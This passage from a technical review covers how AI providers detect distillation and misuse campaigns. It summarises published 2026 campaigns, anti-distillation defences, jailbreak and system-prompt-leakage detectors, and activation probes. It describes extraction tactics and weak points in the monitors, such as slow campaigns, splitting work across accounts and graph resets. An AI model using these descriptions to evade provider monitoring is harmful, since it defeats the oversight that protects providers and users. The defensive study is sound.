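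The 42% figure is tentative because it comes from one small student and one subject, and 4.4 points is only about 18 of the 400 problems. The answers came from existing datasets instead of a live model, and a stronger writer could probably imitate users better. The figure also applies only when the student lacks the skill. A more capable student gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900, and harmless queries did not hurt its performance. Such a small campaign would be very hard to detect.

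Detection can also come too late to prevent much of the gain. The betting method raised the alarm for a simple campaign in the third week, when the student had gained 12.7 points.

### Defences that don't depend on recognising the queries

A provider can also test whether accounts work together by interfering with them. In Khilar's proposal, the provider slows a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether the group's work moves to other accounts. Because the weeks are random, changes in normal traffic can match them only by chance, and the provider can calculate the probability of such a match even if its historical data has been poisoned. Over twelve weeks, there are 2¹² − 2, or 4,094, possible schedules with at least one slow week and one normal week.

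In simulations, the method caught every campaign that moved its work to unflagged accounts, and campaigns that didn't move it lost 40% of their queries. But a harmless team whose software switched accounts automatically triggered the test 82% to 98% of the time. The test also takes three months and slows any legitimate customers in the suspicious group.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make extra accounts less useful without detecting anyone. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, so it can answer the same question in many ways. The system sorts queries into groups by meaning and derives the random numbers from the group and from how many queries the account has already sent there. When two accounts each send their third query in the same group, they get the same random numbers and so tend to get similar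 answers. A customer with one account never gets the same random numbers twice and notices no difference.

The attacker's data is therefore less varied. In the simplest version of the method, which ignores the content of queries, K accounts that each send T queries collect only T different answers. The usual bound on the copy's error on new data then shrinks as 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times as large.

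The measured effect was smaller but still useful. Training on ordinary answers raised a student model's score on school mathematics from 43.6% to 73.4%. With the linked random numbers, the score rose only to 62.7%, so the defence removed about a third of the gain. The defence works less well against campaigns that cover many subjects, or attackers who work out how the system groups queries. Researchers who use many accounts for legitimate tests would also get less varied answers, and Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access.

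### Deciding which accounts to ban

Sun and colleagues used their game between attacker and provider to work out which accounts to ban. The attacker starts with a fixed number of accounts, and the game ends when these run out or after a set number of rounds.

The provider follows a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither the provider nor the attacker can do better by changing only their own strategy. A computer finds this strategy by playing the game many times and gradually favouring the choices that would have turned out better. The equilibrium matters because a rule that works against fast attackers may encourage them to slow down.

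In the experiments, the attacker needed up to six times as many accounts against Sun and colleagues' defence as against Chen and colleagues' method of comparing queries. That figure comes from totals over five query patterns, in which Sun and colleagues' defence banned 6,152 accounts and Chen and colleagues' method banned 1,020. Most of the advantage comes from slower attacks, because at full speed Sun and colleagues' defence banned only about twice as many accounts. It banned about 1.4 times as many accounts as either of the two detectors designed for denial-of-service attacks, which banned over 4,200 each.

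The study treats the number of bans as the number of accounts an attack needs. It doesn't report how many harmless customers were banned by mistake, and a provider would need that figure to judge whether it could use the method. The attacker in the study was also searching for adversarial examples with HSJA, an attack that sends many queries. The detector might have much less to measure in an account that sends 33 ordinary-looking questions a week.

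### What this means for an LSTM with one state per account

An LSTM that keeps a separate state for each account cannot combine evidence across accounts, and the monitors that missed Khilar's distributed campaigns had the same limitation. A longer memory would not fix this. The LSTM could still catch colluders who share a habit visible in each account, such as unnatural timing, which Khilar did not test. But training it to recognise attack-like questions may not be enough. When Khilar used a classifier to separate dataset questions from ordinary chat, it caught no campaigns at a 1% false alarm rate, because the accounts that looked most like datasets each week were harmless.

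The LSTM could instead replace the first step of Khilar's monitor. Its hidden state already summarises an account numerically, so the provider could measure how each state deviates from recent traffic and look for accounts whose states deviate in the same direction. This might reveal colluders who send queries in a similar order or react to answers in a similar way, which Khilar's sums can't reveal because they ignore order. One drawback is that an LSTM's state gives more weight to whatever its gates have kept, while Khilar's sums count every query in the week equally. Another is that an LSTM trained only to recognise attacks in single accounts may discard the weak preferences that colluders share. Khilar's results suggest comparing only the directions of the states, not their sizes, but nobody in these studies tried this with an LSTM.

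If the provider kept one shared state for accounts it has already linked, the structure factor that the LSTM receives in the first example would rise from 1.2 back towards 11. For a patient attacker, the provider could store a weekly score for the linked accounts outside the LSTM, so that evidence from past months doesn't depend on what the forget gate has kept.

Regularly retraining an LSTM on recent traffic risks calibration poisoning, because that traffic may include a slowly growing campaign. The provider could keep an older version running and flag accounts that it scores much higher than the new version does. A person would still need to review the flagged accounts, because some will belong to customers who have found a new use for the hosted model.

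## Extraction campaigns that companies reported in 2026

Khilar's campaigns were all simulated, but in 2026 Anthropic, Google and three US government agencies described real campaigns in which rival developers distilled American language models. Their reports give the size of several campaigns and, in less detail, the evidence that revealed them.

### The accusations

Anthropic attributed the 16 million exchanges in its February report to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by all three and accused four more companies: Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Alibaba's campaign was the largest by far, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July.

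Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of over 100,000 prompts against Gemini. The attacker wanted Gemini to write out its reasoning in the user's language. The prompts covered such a wide range of tasks that Google suspected the attacker was trying to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google doesn't name the attacker, but says that extraction attempts came from companies and researchers around the world.

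In their advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024. At least one detail looks wrong. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release that model until the end of September 2025.

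These are all allegations. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

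### Queries per account per day

For an LSTM that keeps one state per account, the average number of queries per account matters more than the size of the campaign. The table shows this average for the campaigns where Anthropic gave enough figures to calculate it. The second Alibaba row uses figures from a letter that Anthropic sent to two US senators on 10 June, described in Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The other rows use the September report.

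| Campaign | Days | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 45 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 26 |
| Zhipu, cleaning up copied reasoning | 10 | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 5.6 |

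On Alibaba's busiest day, each account sent about 150 times as many queries as an account in Moonshot's relay. Khilar makes the same comparison but divides Alibaba's three-month total by 3,500 accounts, which gives several hundred exchanges per account per day. That calculation is less reliable because Anthropic reports the 3,500 figure only for the peak. Alibaba also used a separate pool of nearly 5,000 accounts until Anthropic banned it, so nobody outside the company can calculate the average for the whole period.

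The other averages assume that every account was active throughout. If Moonshot's accounts lasted only two days each before a ban or a switch, they averaged about 28 requests a day while active, for the same total of about 56 requests per account.

Even 860 queries a day would not look unusual on a busy service. That is one query every 100 seconds, and a popular app or an automated coding tool can easily send more. Google once allowed up to 1,800 queries a minute, and a customer at that limit would reach 860 in half a minute. At the other extreme, Moonshot's 5.6 queries a day come to about 39 a week, close to the 33 a week that Khilar gave simulated colluders to match ordinary chatbot users.

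The two Alibaba rows cover overlapping periods, but their rates per account differ by a factor of more than 30. The September report doesn't explain why. Alibaba may have moved to fewer, busier accounts after a ban, or Anthropic may have counted accounts differently. A detector tuned to one of these rates might do badly at the other, even against the same attacker.

Anthropic's February report gives no dates for the campaigns, so their daily rate can't be calculated. The 24,000 accounts involved averaged almost 700 exchanges each over the full length of the campaigns. Google doesn't give the number of accounts or the length of the campaign it reported.

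### What gave the campaigns away

Much of the published evidence comes from account and network data. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, as if a program were dividing the work between them. It used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a query, to trace the accounts to particular researchers. It also matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic combined metadata with evidence about the computers involved and checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's published product plans.

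An LSTM that reads one account's queries would miss nearly all of this coordination, which is visible only when the provider compares accounts. When a new Claude model was released, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Detecting that shift also requires comparing accounts, because honest customers try new models on the first day too, and one account's switch is weak evidence of extraction.

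Shared wording can be detected in the requests of a single account. Anthropic found that Alibaba added a fixed prompt to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. If its training data included similar attacks, an LSTM reading hundreds of these requests a day from one account would probably have flagged them. But it would hardly have needed its memory of earlier requests, because every request contained the instruction. A classifier that reads requests one at a time could recognise it, and Anthropic had already announced in February that it could detect prompts designed to draw out reasoning.

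The provider could also look for the same wording across accounts, although a popular coding tool can send identical text from thousands of them. Khilar states that Anthropic used the fixed prompt to link Alibaba's accounts. Anthropic describes the prompt but doesn't say how it linked the accounts.

Two of the reported techniques involve the order of requests. For one of them, Anthropic says a company ran an experiment of over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the company used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. This resembles a search for an adversarial example. An LSTM might learn the pattern of many varied failures followed by repeated successes, but only if enough of the requests came from one account. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts the experiment used.

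Moonshot and DeepSeek used the other technique. Claude returns a coded reference to its full reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. The two companies carried these references into new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. A provider could look for this with a simple rule that checks each reference against a record of where it was issued. An LSTM would need the same record as an input feature, so it would add little to the rule.

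### Requests that real customers wrote

Moonshot's relay left much less to detect because the requests came from real customers. They thought they were using Moonshot's own Kimi model, but Moonshot forwarded some of their requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One customer, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, was building an internal system and had no way of knowing that the code was going to Anthropic.

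An LSTM would have had little data to work with, because the accounts averaged 56 requests each over ten days, fewer than the 64 events in each segment on which Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues trained theirs. Most of those requests probably also looked like ordinary work. Khilar identifies this kind of campaign as the hardest to detect from queries. The accounts belonged to a proxy network, a service that resells access and hides where requests come from. Anthropic says it uses metadata to find such accounts.

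The relay may not be typical of Moonshot's activity. Its almost 300,000 requests are little more than 1% of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot from May to July, and the accounts behind the rest may have been much busier.

Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its own models and later sent them to Claude. The conversations came from hundreds of people and were in at least a dozen languages. An LSTM might detect that an account keeps changing language and subject, but a translation service or any app with customers in many countries would show the same pattern. Replayed conversations might also lack the pauses of a person typing, but that would be a weak clue in coding sessions, where software sends many of the requests.

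SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude. Those customers had their own reasons for sending the queries, and the copying began only after the answers had left the service, so neither an LSTM nor any other monitor of incoming queries can detect it. A provider can only look for the resellers who collect the transcripts.

### Detection without an end to the campaign

Anthropic knew about Alibaba's campaign by 10 June, when it wrote to the senators. In that letter it counted 28.8 million exchanges up to 5 June, and in its September report it counted 151 million from May to July. If the company used the same method both times, at least 122 million exchanges came after 5 June, so noticing the campaign was not enough to stop it. The other possibility is that Anthropic had noticed the campaign but missed a large part of it in the first count.

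Attackers replace accounts quickly. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba soon moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic had earlier found one proxy network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe software that switches automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. An LSTM that needs a few hundred queries to recognise an attack has to start again with each new account.

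Anthropic therefore tries to trace accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one. The agencies advise providers to compare activity with each other, because the attackers divide their work among several providers and cloud platforms. They also recommend watching for accounts that use far more than expected for their subscription, reach their maximum usage immediately after opening, or send as much traffic as a large business. A provider can check for all three with simple counts. An LSTM could learn them too, but with either method, a customer who signs up to move an existing app to the service would trigger the second check.

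The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. They report that some attackers have systems that check answer quality and detect such countermeasures. A false alarm would harm an honest customer, who would receive worse answers without knowing why.

### What the reports leave out

The reports can't show how often detection fails, because they contain only campaigns that somebody noticed. Shared payment cards and traceable metadata may be prominent in them because those weaknesses make a campaign easier to find, and more careful campaigns could be missing altogether.

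Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic describes its September cases as the most notable and novel it found, not as typical misuse. Neither Anthropic nor Google reports how many harmless accounts its systems flagged or banned, so their false positive rates cannot be compared with those from the laboratory tests.

The companies made these attributions themselves and have not published enough of the underlying records for an outsider to check them. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its conclusions, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and in its February report it uses the campaigns to argue for US export controls on advanced chips. These interests don't mean the accusations are false. The government advisory provides some support, though perhaps not independent support, because the government and the companies exchange information. In April, the White House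 said it would share intelligence on the campaigns with American AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### Whether providers use sequence models

Neither Anthropic nor Google mentions an LSTM or any other sequence model in these reports. Anthropic lists classifiers, "behavioral fingerprinting" and tools for finding coordinated accounts. The fingerprinting could include a model that processes an account's queries in order, or it could just as well be a set of statistics on volume and timing. Companies have good reason to be vague because attackers also read the reports.

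Google Threat Intelligence Group says only that its systems recognised the attack on Gemini in real time and reduced the risk from it. Real-time detection isn't evidence that Google used a sequence model, because the attacker's instruction about the language of the reasoning could have revealed the campaign in a single prompt.

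## Sequence monitors for language model services

A user who wants a language model's help with something forbidden can split the task into requests that each look harmless. Comparing the requests may reveal little, because the steps of one task can differ in both wording and subject. When an attacker searches for an adversarial image, the queries are near-copies of one picture, and a detector can measure how much their pixels differ. Text has no direct equivalent of pixel distance. A detector can compare embeddings, which are similar for sentences with similar meanings, but an honest customer who rewrites a question three times also produces similar embeddings.

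In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on 582 harmful tasks, each made up of three to thirteen requests to an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email. The monitors were language models that rated how suspicious each step was. When false alarms were limited to at most 10% of harmless conversations, a monitor that read the whole conversation so far and rated the agent's latest action caught 94% of the tasks, while one that read only the latest message caught 78%.

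The monitors were much worse at timing. Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each conversation, from the agent's first harmful step to the completion of the task. The first alert from the monitor with the full history fell inside this window in only 43% of tasks. Most of the other first alerts came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

### A recurrent network for conversations

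*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from the company Highflame, describes the system closest to an LSTM detector for conversations. The system turns each user message into an embedding and feeds it to a GRU, which keeps a memory of the conversation. The team chose a GRU over an LSTM because it needs less computation.

DeepContext was tested on 800 harmless conversations and 210 jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, in this case over several messages. Its F1 score was 0.84, compared with 0.67 for the best of nine other detectors. DeepContext caught 83% of the jailbreaks, after 4.24 messages on average. Its precision of 86% implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the harmless conversations.

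Albrethsen and colleagues did not test DeepContext without the GRU, so how much the memory contributed is unclear. DeepContext also had the highest score on single-message jailbreaks, where memory can't help, so part of its lead probably comes from better embeddings or training data. But giving a detector more text does not replace a good memory. Four language models used as detectors did no better with the whole conversation than with the last five turns, and three of them did worse.

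### AdvGuard: from single prompts to a graph

Developers often give a language model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which may contain trade secrets or safety rules. Some attackers try to extract these instructions over a series of queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGuard, which monitors each session for such attempts. It reads only the user's queries, not the model's answers or the system prompt.

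AdvGuard first scores each query on its own, using a small language model fine-tuned on known extraction attempts. The risk score ranges from 0 to 1, and AdvGuard blocks any query that scores above 0.8. Harmless queries typically score between 0.05 and 0.40.

Queries that pass this check go into a graph much like the one that Query Provenance Analysis builds from images. AdvGuard links each new query to the most similar earlier one if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, the provider measures how similar each of 10,000 varied harmless queries is to its second-nearest neighbour and takes the 80th percentile of these values, so most harmless queries should stay unlinked. AdvGuard then judges each linked group as the image version does, using the group's total similarity, Grubbs's test and a graph neural network.

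AdvGuard does not use the graph to make decisions until a group contains 30 queries. It then checks the graph after every 10 new queries, and blocks the rest of the session if the neural network classifies the group as an attack. Nayan and colleagues chose 30 because smaller groups were hard to classify. In one test, AdvGuard caught 62% of attack queries with a false positive rate of 2.8% when the minimum was 10 queries, and 98% with no false positives when it was 30.

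The graph therefore can't raise an alarm before the 30th related query. If only one query in ten belongs to the attack, that is around the 300th query of the session. The paper doesn't give an average number of queries before detection; its "time to detect" of 10 is the interval between checks. The risk score has to catch any attack that succeeds within a few queries.

### What the graph added

In the main test, Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack methods with five collections of harmless prompts, such as mathematics problems and general instructions. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of attack queries and wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless ones. When the harmless traffic was multi-turn conversations, it caught every attack query and wrongly flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of the harmless ones.

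The F1 scores in the main test are less reliable. The paper describes a mix of one attack query to nine harmless ones. In that mix, a detector that catches nearly every attack query and has a false positive rate of 3.4% would have an F1 of about 87%, but the paper reports 98%. Attacks would also be much rarer on a real service, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

With the other stages removed, the risk score alone caught 69% of attack queries in the multi-turn conversations. Adding the group totals and Grubbs's test raised this to 100%. The neural network mainly reduced false alarms, from 6.7% to 3.2% on WildChat, the log of ChatGPT conversations that Khilar also used. In a separate test with other prompts, including direct requests for the hidden instructions, the risk score alone caught at least 95%. Query history is therefore most useful against attackers who ask less openly.

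When the researchers trained AdvGuard's neural network on three attack methods and tested it on the fourth, it caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks, with no false alarms. They then ran two attack programs that revise their queries after each answer or refusal. The programs recovered 73% to 95% of the hidden prompts word for word without a defence, and at most 1% with AdvGuard. This test is easier than facing an attacker who tries to defeat the graph, because the programs adapt only to get more out of the model.

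Nayan and colleagues did not test an LSTM, so their results don't show whether one would have done better or worse. They also shuffled the mixed streams, which removed most of the information in the query order. The graph needs little of that information, but an LSTM might depend on it.

### Reading the model's internal states

A provider that runs its own model can also monitor the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for every token it reads or writes. A small classifier that takes these activations as input is called a probe. Because the model has already computed the activations, running a probe takes far less compute than running a second language model on the text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes often detected problems earlier than text classifiers did.

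*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe for Beam, a language model from the researchers' company, Reflection AI. The probe checks for requests for help with cyberattacks and for harmful help given by Beam. For each token, it takes 5,120 numbers from one layer of Beam, reduces them to 64, updates a memory of 128 numbers and produces a harm score. The researchers divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label over a million of them for training.

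They compared several ways of combining a token with what came before:

- **minGRU**, the version they chose, is a simplified GRU whose gate depends only on the current token.
- **Mamba-2** is a state-space model, which updates a memory of fixed size by a linear rule that can change with each input.
- **Global attention** compares each token directly with all earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the conversation's length.
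- **Local attention** does this only for the latest 2,048 tokens and uses a minGRU to summarise older ones.
- **Fixed-query attention** keeps a weighted average of all tokens so far, with weights that don't depend on which token is current.

The minGRU comes from Feng, Tung and colleagues (2024), in *Were RNNs All We Needed?*, who write its update as

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ,

where the gate zₜ and the new content h̃ₜ are computed from the current input alone. An LSTM's gates also depend on its memory, which forces training to go through a sequence one step at a time. Without that dependence, a computer can train on all the steps in parallel. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, use the same kind of linear update as Orvieto and colleagues, except that the matrices A and B can vary from step to step. The minGRU has almost the same form, with 1 − zₜ in the role of A, so similar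 results from the two would not be surprising.

### Which memory did best

The test set had 6,282 conversations with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. Alfano and colleagues set each detector's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a separate validation set. The ranking score in the table measures how well a detector separates harmful from harmless chunks at false positive rates up to 10%. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

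| Detector | Ranking score | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minGRU | 0.884 | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.878 | 93.3% | 12.1% | 94.7% | 6.3% |
| Local attention with minGRU | 0.875 | 94.2% | 13.2% | 94.8% | 6.3% |
| Global attention | 0.871 | 95.5% | 16.0% | 94.8% | 5.7% |
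| Probe without memory | 0.835 | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Fixed-query attention | 0.786 | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3, reading the text | 0.781 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The minGRU's ranking score was the highest, but its lead over Mamba-2 was only as large as the standard error of either score, and the top four were practically tied. The probe without memory was clearly worse at finding the harmful chunks, but nearly as good at detecting that a conversation contained harm somewhere.

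The difference at the level of conversations is probably small because the probes read Beam's activations. Beam has already processed the earlier conversation when it computes a token's activations, so even a probe without memory gets some of the context. An LSTM that reads embeddings of separate queries doesn't get this context from each input, so it has to rely more on its own memory. The result is good evidence for recurrent memory inside a conversation, but weaker evidence for an LSTM that follows an account's queries for weeks.

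Memory is also useful only with enough training data. With 10,000 labelled chunks, the minGRU and the probe without memory did about equally well, and the minGRU did better only with more. A provider with few confirmed attacks might gain little from memory.

The labels affected performance more than the type of memory did. When the researchers trained a minGRU with one label per conversation instead of one per chunk, its ranking score for harmful requests fell from about 0.90 to 0.64, while its score for whole conversations rose slightly. This may help explain why *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which judged whole interactions, found that attention performed best by a small margin.

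### False alarms and cost

The 5% setting is too loose for automatic bans. At a stricter setting that flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the minGRU caught 80% of harmful conversations and 65% of harmful chunks. The 5% setting had a lower false alarm rate on ordinary programming work, flagging 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users (0.56%).

The clearest advantage of recurrent memory is that it needs less computation. By the paper's formulas, the minGRU needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token and Mamba-2 about 760,000, however long the conversation is. Global attention needs about 15 times as many operations as the minGRU for a conversation of 19,000 tokens, and about 165 times as many for one of 221,000, which is close to the longest in the test.

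Alfano and colleagues also measured the probe's effect on a running service with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of Beam's four graphics processors, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a separate fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6% but required 25% more processors.

### Where the alerts came

At the 5% setting, the minGRU's first alert fell within the first harmful chunk in 56% of the 2,828 harmful conversations. It came earlier in 10% and later in 28%, and the remaining 6% had no alert. A late alert can still stop the rest of a task, but not a harmful step the agent has already completed.

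Some of the early alerts may be correct. The probe flagged 21% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of the chunks in wholly harmless ones. The researchers read some of the flagged chunks and many appeared harmful, so those chunks may have been mislabelled.

All the detectors got worse as conversations grew longer, though the minGRU kept the highest ranking score throughout. The evidence for very long conversations is limited, because only 29 had more than 128,000 tokens before the chunk in question. The content also changed with length, so the decline may not be due to forgetting.

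The probe also caught most of the recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards. An automated attacker succeeded in 8.27% of 15,507 attempts, and 0.56% of attempts both succeeded and evaded the probe. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so this result doesn't show how the probe would perform against someone who adapted to it.

### Long gaps and multiple accounts

Neither AdvGuard nor the Beam probe has been tested on a campaign with long pauses. Like the image version, AdvGuard keeps only the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory and clears its graph about once a day. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that slow attacks could exploit this, but argue that the evidence has to build up again in each cycle. That argument holds only if a cycle contains at least 30 related queries; with fewer, detection depends on the risk score alone.

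The Beam probe resets its memory to zero at the start of every conversation. It can connect a request with one made 100,000 tokens earlier in the same conversation, but not with one from yesterday's conversation. It has no direct measure of time, so it treats a week-long pause within a conversation the same as a one-second pause.

An attacker who used several accounts would divide the evidence further. Nayan and colleagues explicitly exclude collusion between accounts or sessions. They expect an attacker who spreads out the queries to need more of them, but they didn't measure how many more. Alfano and colleagues tested only separate conversations, so their results don't show whether the probe would detect a task divided among several conversations.

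A provider could save the probe's final memory from each conversation and use it to initialize the probe for that account's next conversation or to look for coordinated accounts. But the probe was trained to detect harm within one conversation, so its memory may not retain information that links conversations. The provider would probably need to retrain the probe on whole account histories, with labels for campaigns as well as for chunks.
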